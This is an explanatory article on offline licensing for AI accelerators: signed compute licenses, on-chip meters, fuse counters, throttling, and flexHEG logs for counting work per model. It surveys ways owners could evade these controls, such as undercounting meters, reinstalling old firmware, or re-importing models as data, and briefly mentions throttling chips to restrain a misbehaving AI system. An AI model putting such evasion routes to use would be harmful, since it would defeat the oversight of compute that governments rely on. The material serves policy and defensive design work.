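# AI chips that count their operations and need a renewed license to keep running

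## What is an AI chip that needs a renewable license?

An AI chip with a renewable license is a processor that runs at full speed only while it holds a signed digital permit for a stated amount of computing. When the permit runs out, the chip stops or slows sharply until it receives a new one. Researchers call this scheme offline licensing. It exists in designs and policy papers, but no known AI chip enforces it.

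*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) gives an example. The license is a short file that contains the identity of one chip, a serial number, and permission to run for 10¹⁵ clock cycles, or ticks of the chip's internal clock. An operator loads the file onto a chip in a data center. The chip confirms that the file comes from the regulator, adds 10¹⁵ ticks to its allowance and begins to work. If the chip ticks two billion times a second (a round figure for current hardware), the allowance lasts 500,000 seconds, a little under six days. When the allowance runs out, the chip halts and searches its memory for another license. It resumes work if it finds one, but if the regulator has declined to issue one, the chip stays idle, even if the owner bought it years ago and keeps it on another continent.

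*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) follows an earlier RAND paper in dividing such a scheme into three parts. The license is the signed file, in effect a temporary password for a set amount of work. The meter is the counter on the chip that records how much of that work the chip has done. Throttling limits the chip when the allowance reaches zero. The chip may halt, run at a small fraction of its speed, or lose only one ability, such as fast transfers to memory. An owner can get unlimited use by defeating any one of the three parts, whether by forging a license, making the meter undercount, or preventing the throttling.

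In export law, a "license" is a government's permission to ship a chip abroad, set out in a legal document for companies and customs officers. The chip reads only its own digital license, and it can have either license without the other.

"Offline" means only that the chip doesn't need a permanent connection to the license issuer. The issuer still has to hold the signing key and decide on every renewal. In Petrie's account, owners of chips without internet access would collect the chips' identity numbers and send them to the regulator, by email if necessary. Somebody could then carry the licenses to the machines as files.

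A license expires without a signal, so it also works on a chip that a smuggler keeps in a shielded room, where a remote "off" command would never arrive. However, the issuer cannot take back an allowance that a chip already holds, so any shutdown is delayed. In *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Tim Fist, Tao Burga and Vivek Chilukuri stress that offline licensing does not imply a power to shut chips down at will, and they do not argue for one. That is right about the hardware, but in practice an issuer who grants a week at a time has something close to an off-switch with a week's delay.

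### The hardware, the signatures and the work

The chips are AI accelerators, such as Nvidia's H100, which are processors that carry out enormous numbers of simple calculations at the same time. Developers of the most capable models link many accelerators together, more than 100,000 H100s in one example from O'Gara and colleagues. High-end AI chips for data centers made up less than 0.00025 percent of all chips produced in 2023, according to a figure O'Gara and colleagues cite, so a rule could cover them without affecting phones, cars or laptops.

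An operation, or FLOP, is one arithmetic step, such as multiplying two numbers, and is the usual unit for the computing that goes into an AI model. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023 and President Trump revoked in 2025, required developers to report any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations. Clock cycles measure running time instead. A busy accelerator completes many thousands of operations in one cycle, while one waiting for data completes almost none. Petrie chose clock cycles partly because every AI chip can count them, and partly because the design only has to switch chips on or off.

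Firmware is the built-in software that starts a chip and controls its basic functions. The manufacturer writes it and can update it. In the simplest designs, the license check is part of the firmware, so an owner who could install altered firmware could delete the check.

Public-key signatures guard against that. A signer has two mathematically linked keys, a private one that stays secret and a public one that anybody may know. The signer uses the private key to compute a signature for a particular file. Anybody with the public key can check that the signature matches the file, but can't use that key to produce a valid signature for a different file. If an owner edits a license from 10¹⁵ ticks to 10¹⁸, the signature no longer matches and the chip rejects the file. In offline licensing, the regulator signs the licenses and the manufacturer signs the firmware. A check called secure boot prevents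 the chip from starting unless the firmware has a valid signature from the manufacturer.

A signature proves where a license came from and that nobody has changed it, but not that the license is new. An owner could load last month's license again every week, and its signature would still be genuine. The chip therefore needs a record of the licenses it has already used. Ordinary memory is a poor place for this record, because the owner could copy the memory before using a license and restore the copy afterward, which would erase the record of that use. Designers want a counter that can only go up, for instance because each step permanently burns a tiny fuse in the silicon. If every new license has a higher number than the last, the chip can reject any license whose number is at or below the one on the counter.

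The same accelerator can be used for training, inference and research experiments. Training adjusts the internal numbers of a model by running large quantities of data through it, and for a leading model this can occupy thousands of chips for months. Inference is the use of a trained model, which happens every time a chatbot answers or an AI agent takes a step. Research experiments are smaller runs in which developers test a method or a data set before committing to a large run, and they mix training with inference. A meter that counts ticks records all three in the same way. To tell a large training run from other work, O'Gara and colleagues would look at further signs, such as the number of linked chips, a steady load near the maximum, and the pattern of traffic between chips. They warn that an owner could make these signs harder to detect by adding useless computation.

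### Where the proposal came from

On October 7, 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department office that administers export controls, restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China. It wanted to slow China's military modernization and surveillance programs, and it said AI models trained on such chips could advance both. A year later, the bureau revised the controls in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) and asked industry whether chip makers could build products that buyers could not combine in large numbers to train big models with dangerous capabilities. Products that prevented this well enough might be exempted from the controls.

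The officials gave the example of a closed group of, say, 256 accelerators that exchange data quickly among themselves but communicate with the outside world at no more than one gigabyte per second. This example involved no license and no counting of operations. They asked for proposals that would be hard to circumvent, with estimates of cost and time, and also invited other hardware-based ideas for limiting large-scale training. Offline licensing is one such idea, and two papers took it up in January 2024, ten days apart.

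*Secure, Governable Chips* (CNAS, 2024), by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers, proposed putting a hardened security module on every high-performance data-center AI chip. The module would stop the chip from working unless its firmware was up to date and, where the rules required an "operating license", that license was current too. The owner would renew the license periodically with the manufacturer or a regulator, much as businesses renew the keys for commercial software. The license was meant for cases where a chip turns out to have reached its owner in breach of an export agreement, or where an owner refuses a check that the law requires. The paper also proposed "verification", in which an owner proves a fact about the chip's work, such as the amount of computing in a training run, without handing over code or data.

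The three authors found that much of the necessary technology was already on the market in chips from AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia. But the chip makers had not generally designed it to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip. The authors estimated that closing that gap would take 18 months to four years, though this estimate was not based on a prototype. To encourage chip makers to do the work, they suggested that the Commerce Department promise better access to export markets for chips with the required features.

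*Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, a working paper by Kulp, Gonzales and colleagues for the research organization RAND, takes its subtitle almost word for word from the Bureau's question. It examines two mechanisms for limiting the use of US-designed chips: offline licensing, and a "fixed set" that restricts networking between chips, similar to the Bureau's example. For each mechanism, it covers which export policy goals the mechanism could serve, who would attack it and how. The division into license, meter and throttling comes from this paper, as does a long list of things a meter might count, from elapsed time and energy to individual multiplications.

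The operating license in the CNAS report is a key that the owner renews periodically, while the license Kulp and colleagues describe expires based on how much work the chip has done. Both kinds control who may use a chip, but only the second, metered kind also controls how much the chip may do, so only metered licenses can add up to a limit on total computing. Petrie's design, from April 2024, is also metered and includes only what a firmware update might deliver.

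### Three aims, each harder to meet

The early papers started with the problem of smuggled chips. Later writers gave more weight to agreements on AI development. A metered license could also, in principle, limit AI research done by AI systems. Each of these three aims needs a stronger mechanism than the one before.

The Commerce Department struggles to stop smuggling because it has no reliable way to learn who holds a chip after export. The December 2024 CNAS paper describes how a smuggler reportedly got 2,400 AI chips into China. He set up a shell company in Malaysia, which bought the chips through a reseller and kept them in a Malaysian data center until inspectors had seen them, then sent them to China. Such a company costs a few thousand dollars and takes hours or days to create, but investigators can need years to expose it. With offline licensing, the chips would have stopped working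 in China once their allowance ran out, unless the smuggler kept obtaining renewals under false pretenses. This is a large gap, because a license does not reveal where a chip is, and a front company that keeps filling in the forms will keep receiving renewals. The CNAS paper therefore pairs licensing with a separate method of checking a chip's location.

Still, this aim tolerates more error than the other two. The issuer only has to answer yes or no for each chip, so a rough meter is enough. Most owners are large companies with little reason to cheat. A few dozen chips escaping the scheme would not defeat its purpose, because an attack matters mainly if somebody can repeat it cheaply on thousands of chips.

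Enforcing an agreement on AI development would be a more ambitious use of the same parts. CNAS listed this among the later applications, and Petrie noted that regulators could withhold all licenses if a new model proved to have very dangerous capabilities. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) presents as licensing's main attraction that it could serve as a pause button, with which governments or an international body could halt large-scale development on chips already in use. Licensing has an advantage here over limits on networking because each chip counts its own work, so a developer can't avoid the count by spreading a training run over distant data centers. O'Gara and colleagues expect such spreading to affect licensing less than it affects limits on cluster size.

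The scheme now has to do much more, however, because it must stop chips whose owners bought them lawfully, including owners in the issuer's own country. The attacker may now be a state with laboratories, money and unlimited time alone with the hardware, rather than a reseller with a shell company. Each side also has to believe that the other side's chips will stop, because a government that suspects cheating has a strong reason to cheat first. If the agreement permits training up to some number of operations, the meter must be accurate as well as hard to disable. Factories are also producing growing numbers of accelerators without any licensing mechanism, as O'Gara and colleagues point out. A party with enough of these older chips could keep its promise on every licensed chip and train its model on the older ones.

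Limiting automated AI research is even harder. AI systems can write code, propose experiments and run them. As they take over more of this work, the pace of research depends less on how many researchers a company employs and more on how much computing it can give its AI systems. A government that wanted to slow this research might therefore ration computing. But the proposals of early 2024 concentrate on large training runs, and automated research need not involve any. It consists of many modest experiments and the inference that AI systems use to reason and write code. A thousand experiments of 10²³ operations each add up to 10²⁶, the reporting threshold in the revoked executive order, though each experiment is far below it.

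So a limit on each training run would miss most of the activity. Each company or state would instead need a quota covering everything its chips do over a period, with all the quotas drawn from a total cap. The alternative is to ration only research, but that requires distinguishing an AI agent that is improving a training method from one that is fixing a customer's software, and both may register as ordinary inference on the chip. Even if the count is accurate, researchers under a quota go on working, whereas a smuggled chip is useless once it stops. If they find a better algorithm, they can do more research with the same number of operations the following year.

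## How does a chip check its license and stop?

All three aims depend on a chip that does not work without permission. Petrie's 2024 firmware design is one way to get this behavior from existing hardware. He wanted manufacturers to be able to deliver it as a firmware update within a year, including to chips already sold, so he kept only what an on/off decision requires.

### Four checks on a small file

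Petrie uses "device ID" for the chip's identity in the license and "license ID" for the serial number. The regulator signs both IDs together with the allowance, so changing any of the three invalidates the signature.

When the owner switches the chip on, secure boot confirms that the firmware comes from the manufacturer. The firmware then searches the chip's non-volatile memory, which keeps its contents without power, for a license that passes four checks:

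- The device ID in the license matches the chip's own.
- The license ID is larger than that of any license the chip has used before.
- The allowance is a sensible number. A negative one fails, for example.
- The signature matches both the contents of the file and the regulator's public key.

Suppose a company owns two chips, A and B, and has one license, number 8, issued for chip A. Chip B rejects the license because it contains A's device ID, and if the company changes that ID to B's, the signature check fails. Once chip A has used the license, it rejects a second attempt because each new license must have a higher number than the last. O'Gara and colleagues instead describe a chip that rejects any license ID lower than the most recent one. A chip that followed this description exactly would keep accepting license 8 indefinitely, since 8 is not lower than 8.

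The owner has to read the device ID to apply for a license, so the ID is not secret. But it must be hard to change, or an attacker could give thousands of chips the same ID and run them all on one license. The check on the allowance probably guards more against the regulator's mistakes than against attackers, who can't alter the figure without making the signature invalid. For example, if the regulator issued a negative allowance by mistake, the meter might read it as a very large positive one.

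The firmware contains the regulator's public key. An owner who replaced that key with their own could sign any license, but secure boot would reject the altered firmware.

Old firmware is harder to block. A version that the manufacturer released before licensing existed has a genuine signature but no license check, so an owner could reinstall it. Petrie proposes rollback protection, in which the chip stores the lowest firmware version it will accept and that number can only rise. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also pairs firmware restrictions with this protection. On a chip already in use, the owner has to raise the number when installing the new firmware, and the regulator would want proof of this. If version 12 has a security hole, any chip that still accepts it remains open to attack, even after the manufacturer has published version 13.

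When a license passes all four checks, the chip records the license's ID and only then adds its allowance to the meter. This order lets the chip confirm that the record exists before it does any work. If the chip added the allowance first, an owner who could block the recording step could use the same license again. If no license passes, the chip sends an error message requesting more licenses and does not compute.

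### A record that the owner cannot wind back

If the chip kept the last license ID in standard flash memory, the owner could restore an old copy of the record and reuse a license. Having the chip sign the record would not prevent this, because the old copy would also have a genuine signature. The design therefore needs a counter that can only go up.

Petrie suggests building the license counter from spare eFuses, the one-time fuses that some chips already use to record their firmware version. An ordinary binary counter doesn't work with fuses, because going from 3 (011 in binary) to 4 (100) turns two ones back into zeros, and a burned fuse can't be reset. The simplest fuse counter burns one fuse per license, and when the fuses run out, the chip can't accept any more licenses.

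Petrie guesses that a current chip might have tens or hundreds of unused bits of this memory. If a chip has 100 fuses and has to last five years, each license must cover about 18 days. With only 20 fuses, each license would have to cover about three months. At 1.7 billion cycles per second, a realistic speed for a data-center accelerator, 18 days is about 2.7 × 10¹⁵ cycles. The example license of 10¹⁵ cycles would last about 6.8 days at that speed, so a chip running continuously would burn all 100 fuses in 681 days.

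A shortage of fuses weakens the regulator's control because each license must then last longer, which delays any shutdown. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes new circuits instead of a firmware update and calculates that 2,000 one-time fuses would be enough for daily licenses over five years. A designer can include that many in a new chip, but nobody can add fuses to a chip already in a data center.

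### A fresh number instead of a record

A chip without suitable memory could request permission every time it starts. It would generate a request containing a new random number, and the owner would pass the request to the regulator, who would sign it and send it back. The chip would accept the reply only if it matched that number. A reply from an earlier start would contain a different number, so the chip could reject it without storing a record of past replies.

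This version relies on the random number generator instead of the memory. Petrie's 2025 paper uses 128-bit numbers and estimates the chance that a new one matches any earlier license at about 10⁻²⁵. (His listed inputs give a tenth as many earlier licenses as he states, so a match would be even less likely.) Guessing is therefore hopeless, and an attacker would do better to tamper with the generator so that it repeats numbers. Petrie concedes that a generator's integrity can be hard to verify. He would combine several sources of randomness and also build some circuits that use a fuse counter instead.

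A data center owner can collect numbered licenses in advance and store them in the chip's memory, so a restart needs no outside help. With fresh numbers, nobody can prepare a license before the chip has started. After a power failure in a cluster of 10,000 chips, every chip would need a new exchange with the regulator before it could work. If the site had no internet connection, somebody would have to carry 10,000 requests out and 10,000 replies back in, presumably in one file each way. Fresh numbers also let the regulator stop the chips sooner, because the owner can't stockpile licenses to use after the regulator stops granting them.

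Neither version gives the license an expiry date. *Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) is a theoretical model of how the people affected by an AI agent could vote on its computing budget, and it assumes a license with both a budget and an expiry date. To enforce an expiry date without contacting anybody, a chip would also need a clock that its owner couldn't set back.

### A full stop or one percent

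While the chip works, the meter counts down by one with every clock cycle. At zero, the chip halts and runs the four checks on the next file in its memory. A halted chip won't compute for its owner, but it stays on because it still has to read files, verify signatures and report errors. The firmware also has to compare the meter with zero often. Petrie warns that an owner might find a way to use the chip that avoids this comparison, so he would tie it to operations that the chip must perform frequently and that are hard to disable.

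According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a chip in the scheme by Kulp and colleagues at RAND drops to 1 percent of its performance when its license expires, rather than halting. For the owner of one chip, this is nearly as bad as a halt, because a job that used to take a day now takes 100 days. But the 1 percent needs no license, so the 2,400 chips in the Malaysian smuggling case could still do the work of 24, and 100,000 chips could do the work of 1,000. Export enforcement could tolerate this unlicensed computing, but anyone enforcing a cap on total operations would have to count it.

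The fallback keeps the chip usable, so its owner can still test it or copy data off it, and a late renewal or a mistake by the regulator does less damage. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), which treats hardware licenses as one way to govern AI without restricting access to models, allows for either throttling or shut-off at expiry. The choice should probably depend on the aim, since shut-off is reasonable for a stolen chip but too harsh for a hospital whose supplier filed a form late.

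Slowing a chip down evenly is hard because the same restriction can slow some kinds of work much more than others. In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma and Forzani (2026) simulated an Nvidia A100, an older data-center accelerator, and restricted parts of its memory system while it performed calculations typical of language models. They wanted to restrain a misbehaving AI system, but an expired license could trigger the same controls. When they cut the L2 cache, a fast memory shared by the whole chip, to an eighth of its size, prefill, the phase in which a model reads its prompt, lost up to 80 percent of its speed. Decode, the phase in which the model writes its answer piece by piece, barely slowed. When they instead made the cache respond eight times more slowly, decode lost 80 percent of its speed and prefill lost hardly any.

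A throttle that restricted only one of these resources would therefore barely slow some work. Even where it did slow the work, an 80 percent cut would leave 20 percent of normal speed, twenty times the RAND fallback of 1 percent. Lower clock frequencies affect both phases more broadly, but the strongest clock cut in the simulation still left prefill at 13 percent of its normal speed. A designer would have to combine several restrictions or make much deeper cuts than Ma and Forzani did to reach 1 percent.

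### What an interruption costs

When a chip loses power, the rest of its allowance disappears. If the power fails after a 6.8-day license has run for two days, the owner loses the other 4.8 days and the chip needs another license to start again. Petrie accepts this loss because saving the balance would require memory that the chip can rewrite but the owner can't. If the owner could rewrite it, they could keep restoring a high balance from a copy. In his 2025 design, the allowance also starts at zero every time the power comes on.

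Restarts also use up fuses, because every restart needs a new license. A chip with 100 fuses that restarts every week will run out after 100 weeks, even if each license could have lasted 18 days.

Lost allowances would also make accounting harder. A regulator can add up the licenses it has issued to find the most work the chips could have done, but not how much they did. An owner who asks for a replacement for those 4.8 days may have lost them in a power failure, or may have used them. Without evidence from the chip, the regulator can't tell which, so it has to either refuse to replace what honest owners lost or give dishonest owners extra computing.

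If one chip halts during a training run, it can hold up thousands of others, because the chips exchange results as they work. Developers already prepare for hardware failures by saving the state of the model at intervals, and after a failure they resume from the last saved copy, or checkpoint. Suppose a run on 10,000 chips saves a checkpoint every hour, and a license expires halfway between two saves. If the run has to go back to the last checkpoint, it loses half an hour of work on every chip, or 5,000 chip-hours, plus the time it takes to restart.

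An owner in good standing can mostly avoid this. Petrie would ideally let each chip store several licenses, so the next one is ready when the meter reaches zero. He doesn't specify whether the data in a chip's working memory survives the halt. If it does, the pause could be very short. A careful operator could also save a checkpoint shortly before the allowance runs out. Under RAND's fallback, the run could still save its state after the license expired. But if data transfers slowed along with everything else, a save that normally takes one minute would take an hour and 40 minutes.

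If the regulator refuses to renew a license, the owner loses the use of the chips but keeps the work up to the last checkpoint. A checkpoint is a file, so the owner can copy it to other machines and continue the run there, including on older accelerators that never check for a license.

### What the H100 already has, and what nobody has built

Petrie lists five security features that the design needs or would benefit from, and rates the importance of each. Nvidia publishes little about the security of its chips, so people outside the company have only patchy knowledge of the H100.

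| Feature | Purpose in the design | Importance | Evidence for the H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware verification and rollback protection | Keeps out altered firmware and old versions that lack the license check | High | Nvidia's product brief lists both |
| Non-volatile memory that an attacker can't easily change | Holds the device ID and the record of used licenses | High, unless the chip requests a license at every start | Rollback protection implies some such memory, but the spare space is unknown |
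| Attestation of the firmware version and license use | Shows the regulator that old firmware no longer runs and that the owner isn't hoarding licenses | Medium | Ansari describes attestation on the H100, but not reports on license use |
| Redundant meters | Make it harder to falsify the count | Medium | Ansari mentions counters for operations, instructions and data transfers, designed for debugging |
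| Tamper evidence or tamper-proofing | Reveals a physical attack, or destroys the chip if somebody attempts one | Medium | The passage that Petrie quotes does not mention either |

Petrie concludes from the product brief that the H100 appears to have everything he rates as highly important. His reasoning is sound, since a chip can't enforce a minimum firmware version unless it stores that version somewhere safe, but his evidence is only two sentences in the brief. He also doesn't establish how many fuses are free, which determines how short a license can be. Nvidia could say how many are free without building anything.

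Petrie roughly estimates that a firmware-only proof of concept would take three months to develop and a more robust version six months. He thinks the change is probably simpler than the limit on cryptocurrency mining that Nvidia added to some of its graphics cards in 2021, because the chip doesn't have to tell one kind of work from another. He warns that nobody can estimate the time accurately without chip details that are not public.

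Those months cover only development. The owners of chips already in use would still have to install the update, and anyone with smuggled chips would have good reason not to. Petrie suggests that governments could require the update by law or, failing that, make it a condition of easy approval for future chip purchases. Manufacturers could also make the warranty depend on it. These incentives would work on large cloud companies, which expect to buy more chips, but would have little effect on smugglers, the scheme's original target. The scheme would work against smugglers only if chips left the factory with the firmware installed and rollback protection set.

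More than two years after the estimate, no public prototype of the firmware design is known. In April 2026, Ansari classed both on-chip metering and hardware off-switches as technically plausible but lacking working prototypes. In July 2026, Ma and Forzani wrote, relying on earlier reviews, that enforcement mechanisms remained largely policy proposals. Their own contribution is a simulation. Chandra and colleagues write that hardware mechanisms "now prototype" this kind of enforcement, but the sources they cite for offline licensing, the CNAS report and Petrie's work, contain designs and no working chip. Petrie has since turned to dedicated circuits, because a skilled attacker with physical access might defeat the firmware version at a single point.

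## What should the meter count?

Petrie's count of clock cycles is enough for switching chips on or off. A regulator who wants to limit how much computing is done, and not only who may do it, needs a count that tracks the work more closely. O'Gara and colleagues adapt a list from the RAND paper by Kulp and colleagues, which pairs each candidate quantity with the work it would track. How the chips operate mostly determines what each count misses and whom it would burden.

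A model's weights are the internal numbers that training adjusts. NVLink is Nvidia's direct connection between accelerators, and PCIe is the standard connection between an accelerator and the rest of its server.

| Quantity | What it tracks | What it misses | Legitimate work it would burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock cycles | How long the chip runs | How much the chip computes in each cycle | Jobs that keep the chip waiting for data |
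| Floating-point operations | Matrix multiplication at high accuracy | Arithmetic in the integer units | Climate models, molecular simulation and other science |
| Integer operations | Matrix multiplication at high speed | Arithmetic in the floating-point units | Chatbots that run on compressed models |
| Memory traffic | Movement of weights, intermediate results and training data | Heavy arithmetic on data already inside the processor | Chatbots that serve few users at a time |
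| NVLink traffic | Training or inference spread over several chips | Any job that fits on one chip | Serving models too large for one chip |
| PCIe traffic | Saving checkpoints, loading data, some distributed training | Long computations with little input or output | Frequent checkpoints and large data sets |
| Energy | How hard the hardware works | Efficiency gains between chip generations | Older chips, and any heavy computing outside AI |

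What the meter counts can change a chip's recorded use several hundredfold for the same work. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) gives the H100's memory speed as about three terabytes a second and its peak arithmetic speed as 1.98 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second. Suppose one H100 runs a chatbot for a single user, and the chatbot has 70 billion weights of one byte each. For each token (a word or piece of a word) it writes, the chip must read all 70 gigabytes from memory, which takes about 23 milliseconds. The arithmetic, at two operations per weight, would take about 0.07 milliseconds at peak speed.

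When a chatbot serves a single user, a cycle meter records as much use as it would for an equally long training run that keeps the chip fully busy. An operations meter records about a three-hundredth as much as it would for the training run, and a memory meter records the maximum. The chatbot's operation count gets closer to the training run's when the chip serves many users at once, because it can read the weights once and use them for everybody. A company that runs thousands of AI agents would work this way, so an operations meter would record much more of its activity than the single-user example suggests.

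Operations look like the natural unit for a total cap, since they track the computing that takes place. Traffic between chips would suit a rule aimed only at giant training runs, but automated research could consist largely of experiments that fit on one chip. Energy readings are hard to falsify without physically altering the equipment, as Petrie and Aarne point out, and data centers already meter energy for the whole building. Ansari cites the language model BLOOM, which used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day in training, or a steady 150 kilowatts, but a climate simulation could produce the same reading.

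### The same license can buy twice the arithmetic

A chip can store a number in 16 bits or, less precisely, in 8. The H100 does about 10¹⁵ operations a second with 16-bit numbers and about twice as many with 8-bit numbers. Petrie's example license of 10¹⁵ clock cycles lasts about 6.8 days, or 588,000 seconds. At peak speed, the chip can do about 5.9 × 10²⁰ 16-bit operations in that time, or about 1.2 × 10²¹ 8-bit operations.

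Suppose a regulator wants to permit 10²⁶ operations and assumes everybody uses 16-bit numbers at full speed. It would issue about 170,000 of these licenses. If the owners then switched to 8-bit numbers, they could do 2 × 10²⁶ operations without breaking any rule. They wouldn't necessarily get twice as much useful work, because 8-bit numbers are less precise and some calculations need more precision.

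Actual jobs run below peak speed, so a cycle allowance sets only an upper limit on operations. Better software brings an owner closer to this limit. A developer who raises a program from 30 to 45 percent of peak speed gets 50 percent more operations from every license.

Newer chips cause a similar problem, because they generally do more arithmetic per cycle. If a new model does 2.5 times as much per cycle as the H100, a license for the same number of cycles allows 2.5 times as many operations. Each license names one chip, so the regulator can look up the model and reduce the allowance in advance. It can't correct for precision this way, because the owner chooses the number format while the chip is running. The regulator could assume the fastest format the chip supports, but then scientists who need high precision would get fewer operations than the license was meant to allow.

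An operations meter could count each number format separately and give it a weight, for example by treating an 8-bit operation as half a 16-bit one. With these weights, a fully busy H100 would use up its allowance at the same rate in either format. The parties to an agreement would have to settle the weights and revise them whenever a manufacturer introduced a new format. The meter would also have to count both floating-point and integer arithmetic, or owners could move work to units it didn't cover.

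None of this matters much for export enforcement, where a rough meter is enough. Petrie also argues that cycles are the closest stand-in for time in use, which is a simple basis for regulation.

### Counters made for engineers

The H100's debugging counters already cover much of what a regulator might want to count. Ansari lists counters for operations, instructions, memory accesses, NVLink and PCIe traffic, and power. A manufacturer could add logic that compares one of these counts with a maximum set by the license.

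However, Nvidia provides these counters so that engineers can see why a program is slow. An engineer resets a counter, runs the program and reads the result, and has no reason to want a false figure. But under licensing, the chip's owner gains from every operation that the meter fails to record. O'Gara and colleagues note that users can control and reset performance counters directly, and want a licensing meter to reset only when permitted, such as when a license is renewed.

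Another problem is that readings sent to a regulator pass through software that the owner controls. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) point out in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* that an owner could make up the readings, or replay readings from a permitted job while a forbidden one runs. Rahman and Tajdari (2026) explain in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* that trustworthy readings would require a tamper-resistant path from the counter, a signature that ties each reading to the chip and prevents replay, and secure boot that covers the monitoring software. Offline licensing needs somewhat less, because the chip itself compares the meter with the allowance, but its firmware still has to receive the true count.

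Ansari considers the existing counters the cheapest way to do on-chip metering but also the weakest against a determined opponent, and would use them for domestic regulation of cooperative cloud companies. This seems right. Contracts, auditors and concern for its reputation restrain a large cloud company, so the counter only has to catch mistakes and casual cheating. A government that has withdrawn from an agreement has none of these restraints.

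A better meter could also keep a lifetime count of the chip's work. The regulator could then compare that count with the licenses it had issued, which would help when an owner claims to have lost an allowance in a power failure. The count has to survive a loss of power, but flash memory is too slow to record every operation and wears out with frequent writing. O'Gara and colleagues suggest saving the count at intervals, perhaps hourly, with a capacitor that stores enough charge for one last save when the power fails. Alternatively, the chip could round the count up at every start. With hourly saves and no capacitor, it would have to add at least an hour's work each time, or an owner could keep work from being counted by cutting the power just before a save.

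### Checking one meter against another

An attacker who interferes with the signals reaching a meter may be able to make it undercount. Petrie, following Kulp and colleagues, would therefore take several readings and compare them. He would start with the chip's clocks, since an AI chip probably has several and they should agree. A mismatch must also carry a penalty, such as losing the rest of the current allowance. Otherwise the attacker could keep trying until an attempt worked.

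Comparing different quantities is harder, because legitimate jobs use the chip in different ways. Suppose an H100 draws high power for an hour while the operations meter shows 1 percent of peak speed. Somebody may have tampered with the meter, but a chatbot that leaves the chip mostly waiting for data from memory would also produce a very low count. Measuring memory traffic can help distinguish the two. A chatbot that kept the memory busy for the whole hour would have moved about 11 petabytes (11 million gigabytes). If the memory meter also shows almost nothing, few legitimate jobs would explain the high power use.

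The comparison has to allow for ordinary variation, and an owner can cheat within that margin. If the chip accepts a 10 percent disagreement, an owner who can adjust a meter precisely could hide nearly 10 percent of the work indefinitely. That would barely matter for export enforcement, but it could be a meaningful advantage under a cap on total work.

Several meters also add little security if one attack can defeat them all. Five counters that send their readings through the same compromised firmware can all be wrong at once. Petrie and Aarne therefore look for independent sources of data. In a simple check of this kind, Rahman and Tajdari compared a graphics chip's own power readings with those from a smart plug at the wall for 49 workloads on a desktop computer. O'Gara and colleagues add that having several meters would let regulators switch to a different quantity if AI development came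 to depend on different resources.

### How much work went into one model?

Each of these meters records the work of a single chip. That is enough to enforce a quota, because the regulator can add up the counts from all of a holder's chips. But to enforce a rule about models, such as a legal threshold for training, the regulator needs to know how many operations went into one model. If 10,000 chips have each done 10²² operations, their owner may have trained one model with 10²⁶ operations or 10,000 unrelated models with 10²² each.

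Petrie and Aarne describe how a developer could hide the size of a training run. The developer might claim that 80 percent of a data center is serving customers when in fact the whole facility is training one model, or it might describe successive stages of one run as separate projects.

In a proposed design called flexHEG, short for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, a separate secured processor checks an AI chip's work against rules that can change over time. Everything that enters or leaves the chip passes through a component called the interlock, which attaches a record of past work to all outgoing data.

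Before a job begins, the operator turns every chip off and on again to clear its memory. Each interlock then gives its chip a new session ID and sets the chip's operations count to zero. When a chip sends data to another chip, its interlock puts its whole log in front of the data. The log lists every chip whose work could have influenced the data, with a count for each. The receiving interlock adds any chips missing from its own log and, for each chip already listed, keeps the higher of the two counts.

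Keeping a separate entry for each chip prevents double counting. In Petrie and Aarne's example, chip A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which does 1,000 more and sends a result back. If each chip kept only a single total, B would report 3,000, and A would add this to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. With separate entries, B returns a log with 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B. A already has its own 2,000, so it adds only B's 1,000 and gets the correct total of 3,000. If A then does another 500 operations, its entry rises to 2,500, and B updates its figure for A the next time A sends it data.

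The log takes up little space. Each chip's entry needs 16 bytes for the session ID and 12 for the count. Twelve bytes can hold a number up to about 7.9 × 10²⁸, which an H100 running at its 16-bit peak would take 2.5 million years to reach. A log covering a million chips takes up roughly 30 megabytes. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a full record of the computations on 100,000 chips would grow by a gigabyte every second.

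Petrie and Aarne consider a 30-megabyte log insignificant beside the gigabytes that accelerators typically exchange. Every message carries the log, so whether it is insignificant depends on the size of the message. A modern network card that handles 100 gigabytes a second would need 0.3 milliseconds to send the log, which is negligible before a long transfer but could seriously delay a short one. To shorten the logs, Petrie and Aarne suggest that some intermediate points in the network could summarize the counts for groups of chips.

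A chip may also keep computing while it sends data, so the log could be out of date before the transfer ends. The interlock would therefore add a margin to the count in advance and stop the transfer if the chip exceeded that margin. These margins don't accumulate, because the receiving interlock keeps the highest count for each chip instead of adding the counts.

Data from outside the system is harder to deal with. A developer could train a model up to the limit, export it, and bring it back as "data" for a new run whose count starts at zero. To guard against this, the interlock would log a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of the incoming data. An auditor could later confirm that they had inspected data with that hash and found that people had produced it. Alternatively, the system could accept only data whose hash an auditor had seen some months earlier. Petrie and Aarne calculate that,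 with a limit of 10²⁶ operations per run and a three-month delay, a developer would need ten restarts and at least 30 months to reach 10²⁷. If the first run began without a delay, the developer would need nine restarts and 27 months of waiting.

Because a chatbot can't wait three months for its user's question, Petrie and Aarne would let in small amounts of unexplained data without a long delay and log the quantity, so that it couldn't build up unnoticed. The interlock also needs a source for each chip's own count, such as the chip's performance counters, code or power use. If that count is false, every log that includes the chip will contain the error.

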